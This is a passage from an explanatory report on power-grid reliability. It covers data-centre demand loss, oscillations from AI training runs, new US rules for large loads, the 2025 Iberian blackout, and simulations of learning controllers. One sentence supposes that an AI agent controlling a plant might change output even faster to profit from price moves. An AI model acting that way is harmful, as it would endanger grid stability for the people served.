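Voltage was the more immediate concern. Capacitor banks supply the reactive power that heavily loaded lines consume. When the load disappears, the lines need less reactive power, but the capacitors keep supplying it until an operator or automatic equipment disconnects them. The surplus raises the voltage, which can damage equipment and cause more disconnections. On 22 July, generators near the data centres had to absorb 266 megavars of reactive power, and generators further away absorbed 150.

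NERC notes that planners have long prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. An N-1 study of the failed Virginia line would not show the 3,800 MW loss unless the planner knew how the data centres' backup systems were set.

Reconnecting the data centres too quickly can leave the grid short of power. By the time they are ready to return, operators have reduced generation to match the lower demand. If 3,800 MW returns evenly over 30 minutes, generators have to add about 127 MW a minute. If all the sites return in the same minute, the grid is short by 3,800 MW, as if several large power stations had failed. NERC reported no significant trouble with reconnection in 2024, but recommended that operators agree with large customers on how quickly they may return.

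### AI training and forced oscillations

Data centres that train AI models can disturb the grid even when they stay connected. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on separate pieces of data, then pause to exchange results before they all begin the next step. They draw much more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the site's consumption rises and falls with each step. Suppose 100,000 chips draw 1 kW each while calculating and half that while exchanging results. The site's demand then swings by 50 MW in each step, or 15 times a minute if a step takes four seconds.

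Engineers call the result a forced oscillation because an outside source keeps driving it. The Dutch batteries' oscillations came instead from controllers reacting late to one another's effects. A training run doesn't measure or respond to the grid, so it isn't a controller in the sense used here. Its loop gain is zero, and the oscillation dies away once the run stops.

The size of the oscillation depends strongly on its timing. Groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other through the lines between them, like weights joined by springs. Each pattern of swinging, called a natural mode, has its own frequency, typically between 0.1 and 1 Hz for modes that span large regions. A push that arrives in time with a natural mode builds up a much larger swing, which is resonance. For a single mode, the amplification is

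A = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Here r is the frequency of the push divided by that of the mode, and ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the mode dies away by itself. A is the size of the swing compared with the effect of a very slow push of the same strength. With a damping ratio of 5%, the formula gives:

| Frequency of the push, relative to the mode | Amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
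| 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 |

A real grid has many natural frequencies, and the effect of swings in power demand also depends on where the load is connected. But a change that seems to affect only the training run, such as giving each chip more data per step, could move the swings onto or away from one of these frequencies.

A power station has already caused this kind of resonance in the eastern North American grid. In January 2019, a faulty input to the controls of a steam turbine in Florida made its output swing by about 200 MW every four seconds. The swings were close in frequency to a natural mode of the grid, and NERC later found that they spread as far as New England and lasted about 18 minutes.

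Public measurements from AI training are sparse. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that simultaneous changes in its chips' power use could total tens of megawatts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, uses data from real training runs and warns that power swings at critical frequencies could physically damage grid equipment. NERC has observed "significant oscillations" from large loads, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. None of these sources shows that a training run has yet caused a resonance as widespread as the one in 2019.

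Choukse and colleagues tested three kinds of remedy and recommend combining them. Software can give the chips extra work during the pauses, which keeps consumption steady but wastes energy. The chips themselves can limit how fast their power changes and keep it above a minimum, which also wastes some energy. Batteries can supply the peaks and recharge in the pauses.

Flattening the 50 MW swing in the example would take little stored energy. A battery would have to supply 25 MW for two seconds and then absorb 25 MW for two seconds, which is about 14 kWh each way, less than an electric car's battery holds. The difficult part is switching between supplying and absorbing 25 MW every few seconds for months.

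Swings in power demand from unrelated training runs usually have different periods and partly cancel. But a single run spread over several sites would make demand at those sites rise and fall together, so the grid operator would have to consider their combined effect.

### The new rules for large loads

Before 2026, NERC relied on giving advice, because its mandatory standards applied to generators and grid companies but not to data centres. After the 2024 event, it issued recommendations and drafted a guideline, which received more than 800 comments (NERC, 2026).

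On 16 April 2026, NERC's board then voted to issue a Level 3 alert, a more urgent notice in which NERC calls on the industry to take specific steps, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). In the alert of 4 May, NERC tells transmission planners to study and model large computing loads as they would power plants, according to Compute Law Blog's *NERC grid reliability rules for large AI data centers*. Better models would have helped planners foresee the July transfer, but they don't change how any backup system behaves.

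FERC, the federal energy regulator, acted twice before the July event. On 18 June, FERC (2026) ordered PJM to show why its rules for connecting large loads were adequate, because FERC was concerned that they lacked ride-through requirements and limits on how fast large loads could change their consumption. On 16 July, six days before the transfer, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads, and required a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027.

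*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC filed in November. The drafts listed in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover connection studies, data for computer models, communication with operators, coordination of protection systems and monitoring of disturbances. The drafts will give operators much of the information they lacked in July but set no minimum for ride-through, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027.

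PJM did not wait for that. On 16 November it asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, effective 16 January 2027, as PJM Inside Lines reports in *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year. Texas already has an approved standard, which Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compare with PJM's September proposal and a draft from MISO, the system operator for much of the central United States:

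| | Status | Time to regain 90% of earlier consumption after voltage recovers | Existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | Approved | 2 seconds | Many exempt |
| PJM | Filed with FERC | 2 seconds in the September proposal | One year to comply |
| MISO | Draft | 1 second | – |

The most important difference is the treatment of existing sites. Texas exempts data centres that were operating, or had approval to start, by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed a connection agreement by then. It also delays full enforcement until 2028 for voltages between 50% and 80% of normal. A similar exemption in Virginia would have left the July problem largely in place, because the 3,800 MW came from data centres that were already running.

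PJM and Texas would let a data centre reduce its consumption during a deep dip as long as it returned promptly. The requirement also has to cover repeated dips, because each dip in 2024 lasted less than a tenth of a second and most of the lasting loss came from the number of dips. Dominion's connection rules require certain large loads to survive at least six reclosing attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 sequence. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, requires loads to survive only two consecutive disturbances, so a data centre that leaves at the third dip could still comply.

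### The case for the rules and the objections to them

The operators argue that the transfers are growing faster than their ability to manage them. David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, called the situation "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing loads and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. A single fault could not affect all of this load, because a voltage dip weakens with distance, but new sites near existing ones would increase the amount that can disconnect at the same time.

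PJM also cites its experience with solar and wind inverters, for which it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019. Voluntary guidance did little to stop inverters elsewhere in the United States from disconnecting, which is a good reason to make the rules for data centres mandatory.

Data-centre owners can reasonably object that their backup systems exist to protect computers. Under a long-standing industry guideline, computer equipment has to survive a complete loss of voltage for only 0.02 seconds. The dips of 2024 lasted two to three times as long, though the voltage did not fall to zero, so it was sensible for batteries to take over. It is harder to decide when a site should return to grid power. Returning after every dip wears the batteries and exposes the site to the next dip, but staying on backup leaves grid operators to deal with the lost demand.

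This disagreement is narrower than it first appears. At a conference that NERC (2026) held in February, one presenter recommended that data centres stay connected as much as possible, return quickly after short interruptions, and switch to backup in the traditional way only for long ones. That is close to what PJM wants. Sites whose batteries and controls can already do this may be able to comply by changing a setting. Sites with flywheels and diesel engines may need new equipment, which makes a one-year deadline much harder to meet.

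Owners and other commenters have also influenced who must comply. NERC first proposed to register computing loads from 20 MW that connect at 60 kV or above, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC (2026) revised the criteria after comments, and *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the version that passed the industry's final ballot in October starts at 50 MW and 100 kV. The higher threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but a hundred 40 MW sites with the same settings, all below the threshold, could still remove 4,000 MW of demand at once.

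Legal authority is also in dispute. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to curtail large loads that had not brought matching new generation. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. The ride-through proposal has better prospects because FERC had asked PJM about the missing requirements.

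### Flexible data centres and shared signals

Some data centres are starting to slow or postpone computing jobs when power is short, which can help the grid for minutes or hours at a time. PJM is exploring this with Emerald AI and other companies, and *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) lists an NVIDIA site in Manassas, Virginia, among the places where it is under way or planned. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other grid operators made flexible demand a focus of their November filings to FERC.

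Flexible scheduling would not have prevented the July transfer, because a voltage dip ends before a scheduler can move any jobs. A data centre with flexible scheduling will still disconnect from the grid if its backup system is set to transfer at the third dip. It also needs ride-through, the ability to stay connected during voltage dips.

Over longer periods, the effect depends on which signal the software responds to. Suppose forty sites of 100 MW each cut their consumption by a quarter when the power price passes the same threshold. Together they remove 1,000 MW of demand, possibly within seconds, because chips can cut their power use much faster than most power stations can change their output. When the price falls again, all forty sites raise their consumption. This is the midnight car-charging problem with far fewer and larger participants, and it can arise whether the software uses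 a fixed rule, an optimisation or a learned policy.

If PJM instead sends each site its own target and a maximum rate of change, it can spread the same 1,000 MW over ten minutes. PJM's Christopher Pilong told FERC that data centres should follow operating instructions as dependably as power stations do. Under that arrangement, flexible data centres would reduce the risk, because PJM would know in advance how much demand would change.

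An instruction from the operator is still a shared signal. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, PJM warned large customers in three areas, including Dominion's, that they might have to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst reports that PJM never gave the instruction. Moving 3,800 MW evenly over 15 minutes would shift about 250 MW a minute, which is much easier to manage than losing 2,970 MW in under half a minute. But if every site waited until the last minute, the result would resemble the event of 22 July. A false instruction could have the same effect, and PJM lists coordinated malicious acts among its concerns about large loads.

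Limits on the rate of change would reduce both dangers and make reconnection after a fault safer. PJM left these limits out of its November filing and plans to develop them in early 2027.

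## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. It was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on an investigation by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators.

In Virginia, the voltage rose after data centres left the grid, and operators regained control within minutes. In Spain, rising voltage disconnected power plants, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, too soon for operators to step in. Nearly all the equipment that acted in those seconds followed fixed rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's findings, reports that Portugal's grid was fully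 back shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission grid at about four in the morning.

### A sunny day with few plants controlling voltage

The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) reports that electricity for 28 April cost €18.50 per MWh on average, less than a third of the 2024 average, and that the price was zero or negative around midday. Cheap solar power displaces some gas-fired plants from the market, and Spain relied on conventional plants like these to control its voltage. Operating Procedure 7.4 required them to absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose and less when it fell. Most wind and solar plants followed a different rule that tied their reactive power to their output, regardless of the voltage.

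Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, had scheduled ten conventional units to control voltage on 28 April. One of the two units in the south-west broke down the evening before. Red Eléctrica kept another unit running for voltage control in Andalusia, but only until two in the morning. The number of large voltage-controlling generators online that day was the lowest in recent years, according to the US research institute EPRI.

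### The two oscillations

At 12:03, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal began to swing about 0.63 times a second. The swings lasted almost five minutes and moved the voltage at some substations on the 400 kV grid by more than 30 kV. The expert panel classified the swings as a forced oscillation and traced them to converters (the power electronics used in inverters) in one area of southern Spain.

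Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) is more specific, pointing to a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz that was producing about 250 MW. The plant's output swung strongly, but the output of other plants at the same connection point and at nearby substations did not. Because grid conditions at the connection point were normal, Red Eléctrica suspected a fault in the plant's internal controls and said the owner should explain it. The evidence that a converter drove the oscillation is strong. The evidence against this plant is also good, but it comes from Red Eléctrica, which was itself under scrutiny.

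A slower oscillation of about 0.2 Hz followed from 12:19 to 12:22. This is one of the continental grid's natural modes, in which generators in the west and east swing against those in the centre. Red Eléctrica calculated that the damping of this mode had dropped from 20% to 5% during the earlier oscillation. This meant that each swing would be 73% as large as the one before it, instead of about 28%, at which a disturbance disappears after a few seconds. Red Eléctrica also detected the 0.6 Hz oscillation again just before the slower one began, so the solar plant may have helped to start both.

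### Why damping the oscillations raised the voltage

The Spanish and French operators followed a procedure they had agreed in advance. They reduced Spain's exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW in two steps and set the direct-current link between the countries to a constant 1,000 MW. Red Eléctrica also reduced exports to Portugal and connected more 400 kV lines, which strengthened the electrical connection between regions. These measures ended the oscillations, but the lower exports and the additional lines also raised the voltage.

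A high-voltage line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on the voltage, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. When it supplies more than it absorbs, the surplus raises the voltage. If a line supplies 100 megavars (Mvar) and absorbs 120, it takes 20 Mvar from the grid. If lower exports then halve its current, it absorbs only 30 Mvar and feeds 70 Mvar into the grid. Connecting a second, identical line at the original load also halves the current in each line, but the pair supplies 200 Mvar and absorbs 60, so it feeds in 140 Mvar.

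The market strengthened the effect. To export less, Spain had to generate less, and the cheapest offers to reduce output came mainly from solar plants in the south. Cutting production there reduced both the load on the lines all the way to the French border and the reactive power that these plants absorbed.

Red Eléctrica's staff could counter high voltage with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some reactors when the oscillations lowered the voltage. They began reconnecting reactors at 12:22, but by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Red Eléctrica also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up, which would have taken an hour and a half.

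### The last minute and a half

At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kV, within normal limits. The grid collapsed 84 seconds later. The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E, Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller wind and solar plants by 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
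| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
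| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses |

The first reduction of 500 MW mattered mainly because the plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stays in a constant ratio to their output. For a plant with output P and power factor pf, the reactive power is

Q = P × tan(arccos pf)

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it produces. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that reducing output by 500 MW therefore removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. The plants still absorbed reactive power, but less of it as the voltage rose. A plant that controlled its voltage would have absorbed more.

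The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, so its loss removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction had. The voltage on the 400 kV side rose from about 418 to 424 kV.

The relay tripped for high voltage when the transmission grid was at 418 kV, although Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, because it measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where the plants feed a 220 kV network. Red Eléctrica thinks the transformer's tap changer, which adjusts the ratio between the two sides in steps, was too slow. For example, if it had adapted to the low voltage during the oscillations, 380 kV on the transmission side might give a normal 220 kV on the plants' side. If the transmission voltage then returned to 418 kV before the ratio changed, the plants' side would reach 242 kV. That is 10% above normal, while the transmission grid would be only 4.5% above.

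### How one trip caused the next

The cascade continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage enough to trip more plants. Suppose four groups of plants disconnect when the transmission voltage reaches 418, 423, 428 and 433 kV, and each disconnection adds 6 kV. At 418 kV, the first group trips and raises the voltage to 424 kV, which trips the second group, and this repeats until all four have disconnected. If the thresholds were 10 kV apart, the voltage would stop at 424 kV and the other three groups would stay connected.

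Spain had very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on its grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its 400 kV grid could operate at up to 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some tripped earlier than the rules allowed. Every plant that disconnected raised the voltage for its neighbours, so the cascade needed no communication between plants.

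Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada trip and the next large one, which was enough time for automatic equipment to act but too little for a person to decide which reactor to connect. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that only generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs (electronic devices that regulate voltage within a fraction of a second) could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

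### Why the usual defences failed

*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) points out that the large blackouts in Italy in 2003 and across Europe in 2006 spread as one line after another tripped. In that kind of cascade, power from a failed line overloads its neighbours. In Spain, the lines were carrying less power than before, which helped to raise the voltage. An operator who looked only for overloaded lines would have thought the grid was becoming safer.

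The blackout did not start with a shortage of generation either. The three groups of trips removed about 2,010 MW, less than the 3,000 MW reference incident for continental Europe. Power flowed in from France to replace it, and imports reached 3,807 MW. But high voltage kept disconnecting plants until the generators in Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the continent. The frequency collapsed at the end of this sequence. According to the final report, as quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

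The automatic defence plans responded to falling frequency. They disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and customers from 49 Hz. The panel found that the plans had worked as designed. Disconnecting demand is the correct response to a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines and raises the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect.

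The direct-current link also worked as configured when it kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power. The operators had set it to constant power 22 minutes earlier to damp the oscillations.

Relays on the French border finally contained the disturbance by disconnecting the lines after the grids on either side had lost synchronism. France lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, and the rest of Europe was almost unaffected.

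### What the operator, the generators and the government disputed

In June 2025 Red Eléctrica mainly blamed the power plants. It said conventional generators had not absorbed the reactive power they were supposed to, and that several wind and solar plants had disconnected even though the voltage at their connection points was within legal limits. It argued that its own planning had been correct because it was entitled to assume that generators would follow the rules.

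The government's report, published the same week, also criticised Red Eléctrica. It found too little capacity for controlling voltage, failures in planning and premature disconnections, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025). The electricity companies' own study, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC (2025) and the consultancy Compass Lexecon, used data from members of the industry association AELEC. INESC TEC and Compass Lexecon called their conclusions preliminary and said that a fuller analysis needed information that only Red Eléctrica had.

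The panel's final report supports part of each side's case. Some conventional generators missed the target of matching the required reactive power at least 75% of the time, as Red Eléctrica had complained. But the rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond, and those that missed the target paid no penalty. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Staff at Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, switched the reactors by hand and could not see in real time how far the generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid needed, pv magazine reports.

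The panel largely settled the technical question, finding that the main failure was in voltage control and that no single fault explains the blackout. It left legal liability to the national authorities.

The public argument was mostly about whether Spain depended too much on renewable energy and should keep its nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The findings do not fully support either side. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* interpreted the factual report to mean that renewable plants had neither started nor accelerated the blackout. This is hard to reconcile with the final report, because the plants that disconnected in the decisive 21 seconds were wind and solar. However, Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, and most could have performed better with different settings.

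### Rooftop solar and price signals

Small solar systems probably contributed to the voltage rise, but it's unclear how much. Their inverters switch off when the local voltage is too high. The houses they supply then draw power from the grid instead, which looks to the operator like an increase in demand. More power flows into the local networks and less along the export lines, so the voltage on the transmission grid rises further.

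Rooftop solar systems switching off could explain the extra 317 MW of net demand in the minute before the Granada trip. The factual report left open whether solar systems had switched off, people had used more electricity, or both. For the final report, the panel obtained data from two inverter manufacturers, which showed that rooftop systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. Red Eléctrica had noticed a larger jump in net demand, of about 845 MW, around 12:22 and attributed nearly 700 MW of it to systems below 1 MW. It cannot observe such systems directly, so it estimated their share by subtracting the contribution of the plants it could measure.

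The evidence on prices is weaker. Red Eléctrica complained that solar plants change their output within seconds when market prices change, faster than the grid's regulation can follow. ENTSO-E agrees that some plants changed output so fast that the effect on voltage resembled switching equipment on or off. When plants operate at a fixed power factor, a change in a common price can therefore move the voltage of a whole region, even though no trader intends or measures this.

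A price change did not necessarily cause the 500 MW reduction. Red Eléctrica says the plants were following their schedules, which at that time probably included the export cuts it had ordered itself. It doesn't say how much of the reduction was due to prices. The case shows that many plants reducing output together can endanger the voltage, whether they are responding to a price or an instruction.

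### Changes to voltage control

On 12 June 2025, the Spanish authorities updated Operating Procedure 7.4 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to both PV Tech and Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025). Red Eléctrica wanted to require this of every plant capable of it, with penalties for those that fail.

In March 2026 the panel went further, recommending that generators use voltage control instead of a fixed power factor wherever possible and that operators automate their shunt reactors. It also recommended that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other countries do. This would restore a margin of at least 15 kV below the level at which plants may disconnect. Under the recommendations, small solar systems would also have to ride through short periods of high voltage. The technology for these changes already exists, but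 the panel has no power to enforce them.

Red Eléctrica also proposed that plants take ten minutes to change their output. Current rules require some of them to do it in 100 to 120 seconds. The 500 MW reduction took about 48 seconds. If it had taken ten minutes, staff would have had time to use reactors to offset the loss of 100 Mvar of absorption. TenneT's proposed speed limit for Dutch batteries was also meant to stop fast equipment from changing output before slower controls could respond.

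Voltage control at every plant also needs careful design, because neighbouring plants that respond to the same error can overcorrect it together, as the Dutch batteries did. Engineers can limit each plant's response, but they also have to test how the converters behave with the grid and with one another, because the oscillation at 12:03 probably began in the controls of a single plant.

### What AI agents would have changed

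Neither ENTSO-E nor Red Eléctrica names an AI system among the causes. A government working group on cybersecurity collected about 133 GB of data and monitored forums where attackers might claim responsibility, but found no relevant activity there. Machine-learning forecasts may have influenced some of the plants' schedules, but their role would have been small and indirect.

The blackout can still help to judge what would happen if AI agents controlled the same equipment:

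| Equipment | Control on 28 April | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive power of wind and solar plants | Fixed rule | Could respond to voltage, as an ordinary voltage controller can |
| Overvoltage relays | Fixed rule | No change if the relays stay in place |
| Shunt reactors | People | Could switch within seconds, as a simple automatic rule can |
| Output schedules | Market results and operator instructions | A shared price could still move many plants together |
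| Direct-current link | Fixed setting chosen by operators | Could stop exporting, if its limits allowed this |
| Emergency disconnection of customers | Fixed rule based on frequency | Would still raise the voltage |

When a plant that absorbs reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, however intelligent the plant's controller is. This physical effect is the central link in the cascade. An AI agent could have helped by connecting reactors in the 19 seconds after the Granada trip, but so could a much simpler program. An agent could also have done harm, for example by changing a plant's output even faster to earn more from a price change.

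Any such agent would also have needed information that the operators lacked. The voltage on the transmission grid looked acceptable while relays inside the plants were close to tripping, and nobody could monitor most of the rooftop systems. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that estimates the voltage at each relay and calculates whether the next event would trip it before other equipment could respond. When the data are too poor to tell, the tool reports that it cannot classify the plant as safe. In their simulations, which included a 2,000-node grid with the same kind of cascade, no plant that the tool classified as safe tripped within the assessed period.

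## Experiments with controllers that learn

The voltage control that experts recommended after the Iberian blackout can cause a known problem called hunting, in which neighbouring inverters overcorrect the same error and push the voltage back and forth. Hunting can occur without AI, and the condition that prevents it in simple inverters also limits how strongly learned controllers can safely respond.

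### How two inverters hunt

Many inverters follow a fixed rule called volt-var control. They absorb reactive power when the local voltage is too high and supply it when the voltage is too low, in proportion to the error:

q(t+1) = −k × (v(t) − v_target)

Here q is the reactive power the inverter supplies, v is the measured voltage and k is the slope, or strength, of the response. At each step, the inverter responds to the voltage measured in the previous one. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (Russell, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) uses a step of one second.

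Each inverter also changes its neighbours' voltage. Let J be a matrix of sensitivities, in which each entry is the voltage change at one inverter per unit of reactive power from another, and let K be a diagonal matrix of the slopes. If e lists how far each voltage is from its resting point, then

e(t+1) = −J K e(t)

The errors die out if the spectral radius of JK, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below one, and can grow without limit if it is above one. The spectral radius is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of errors grows or shrinks at each step, so it serves as the loop gain of the whole group.

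Russell and colleagues give the sensitivities for two neighbouring points on a real local power line in Vermont. In their units, one more unit of reactive power at A raises the voltage by 1.5504 at A and 1.5505 at B. One more unit at B raises it by 1.5504 at A and 1.6144 at B. Each inverter affects its neighbour almost as much as itself, because they share nearly all of the line to the substation. With a slope of 0.5 at both, the result is:

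| Inverters in operation | Factor per second | A 1% voltage error after five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.78 | 0.3% |
| B only | 0.81 | 0.3% |
| Both | 1.57 | About 9% |

Each inverter would pass a test on its own, but the two are unstable together. If their slopes are equal, both must stay below 0.32 for the pair to be stable, about half the limit for either one alone. For larger groups, *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) gives a cautious limit of one divided by the sum of the sensitivities between an inverter and the whole group, including itself. Each new neighbour increases that sum and so lowers the limit.

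Russell and colleagues then simulated 30 solar sites on the Vermont line, using real load data from 2024. An optimiser chose the slopes that gave the best resting voltage while keeping the spectral radius just below one. When the researchers made every slope 10% steeper, the voltage swings grew until they exceeded the grid's physical limits.

Changing the inverters' output gradually helps a great deal. If each inverter moves only a fraction a of the way to its new output at each step, the limit on the spectral radius rises from 1 to 2/a − 1, or 39 when a is 5%. With a at 5%, slopes 25 times as steep were stable, and the voltages settled after about 9 steps on average instead of 389. The inverter standard does not strictly require this gradual adjustment.

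### What changes when controllers learn

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers learn together from rewards such as money saved, much as the two parties did in the simulated Dutch balancing game.

Each controller's environment includes the other controllers, whose behavior changes while it learns. For example, a battery that has learned to charge at a cheap hour needs a new policy once many others have learned to do the same and made that hour expensive. *Multi-Agent Systems for Decentralized Control and Management of Active Power Grid Peripheries* (Mamun, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 papers, lists this shifting environment among the field's unsolved problems.

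Shared training data can cause a correlated response even without a common setting or supplier, because two companies that train controllers on the same price history will tend to find the same cheap hours. Copies of one trained policy are even more alike, and researchers often simulate such copies through parameter sharing, in which all the controllers use one neural network.

### Cars that learn to share a transformer

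The earlier example of 500,000 electric cars left open whether charging programs that learn from experience would spread their charging over the cheap hours. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 simulated cars that shared one transformer and did not communicate with each other. The price fell as solar output rose, based on four years of Belgian data. When more cars tried to charge than the transformer could serve, the simulation disconnected the excess at random.

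The researchers compared the learners with a fixed rule that picks the cheapest quarter-hours and picks again whenever the transformer is full. This rule is the best possible when prices are known exactly and every car can charge at once. But when the transformer could serve only 20–30% of the cars at a time, the rule performed worst on both average reward and the number of cars that left without enough charge. Cars that used one of three policy-gradient methods, which gradually adjust a neural network towards actions that led to high rewards, did best, so they had at least partly learned to spread out their charging without a central scheduler.

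The researchers then mixed two kinds of learner. Ten cars used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the three policy-gradient methods. The other ten used linear Thompson sampling, a simpler method that estimates the payoff of each time slot and sometimes tries slots whose payoff is less certain. When all 20 cars used Thompson sampling, they quickly found a good policy and later improved on it. In the mixed group, with room for 30% of the cars, the Thompson sampling cars again found a good policy quickly, but their results then declined as the PPO cars learned to work around the time slots they chose most often.

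A company that tested the simpler method only with copies of itself would have missed this. But the PPO cars needed about 500 simulated days to gain an advantage, and they gained none when the transformer could serve 70% of the cars.

### Batteries that were trained separately

Controllers trained separately can work well alone but fail together. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for three 60 kW batteries on a simulated low-voltage network. Each controller learned from its own smart meter's data and a simple model of the rest of the network. Each battery reduced voltage problems at its own location when it ran alone. When all three ran together, they charged simultaneously and pulled the voltage below the lower limit of 95% of normal.

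During training, no neighbour had helped to correct the voltage, so each battery learned a response strong enough to correct it alone. When three batteries responded together, the combined response was too strong. The two hunting inverters had the same problem, but here the controllers had learned the strength of the response themselves.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, neighbouring batteries exchange their planned actions and adjust them by solving a small optimisation problem. This greatly reduced the violations with three batteries but failed with six. The second multiplies every action by a common factor between 0 and 1. The factor had to be above about 0.5 with three batteries, because weaker responses could not correct the voltage, but below about 0.4 with six. The right strength therefore depends on how many other batteries respond, which a controller cannot learn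 if its battery is trained alone.

Each simulated battery holds 3 MWh, enough for about two days at full power. Real home batteries hold only a few hours' worth, so running empty would be a bigger problem for them.

### Households that copy a profitable schedule

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses Belgian smart-meter data to simulate 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries. The households trade in a local market that sets a new price every 15 minutes.

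A single household can earn about €1.13 a day by charging its battery from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharging it from 18:00 to 22:00. As more households copy this schedule, the midday price rises and the evening price falls. The schedule loses money once about 210 to 240 households follow it, which is at most a fifth of the total.

The best learned policies cut a household's average net cost from €1.20 a day to between €0.69 and €0.77. How the policies used the batteries depended on whether the households shared a neural network. In the PPO version with separate networks, some households learned to charge at midday and discharge in the evening while others didn't, so the price difference stayed large enough to be worth using. With a shared network, no household learned to do this. They all sold the energy their batteries held at the start and then left the batteries nearly empty. Pan and colleagues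 suggest that shared networks have difficulty learning outcomes in which households must behave differently from one another. Here the correlated response left batteries idle, which wastes equipment but doesn't cause a surge.

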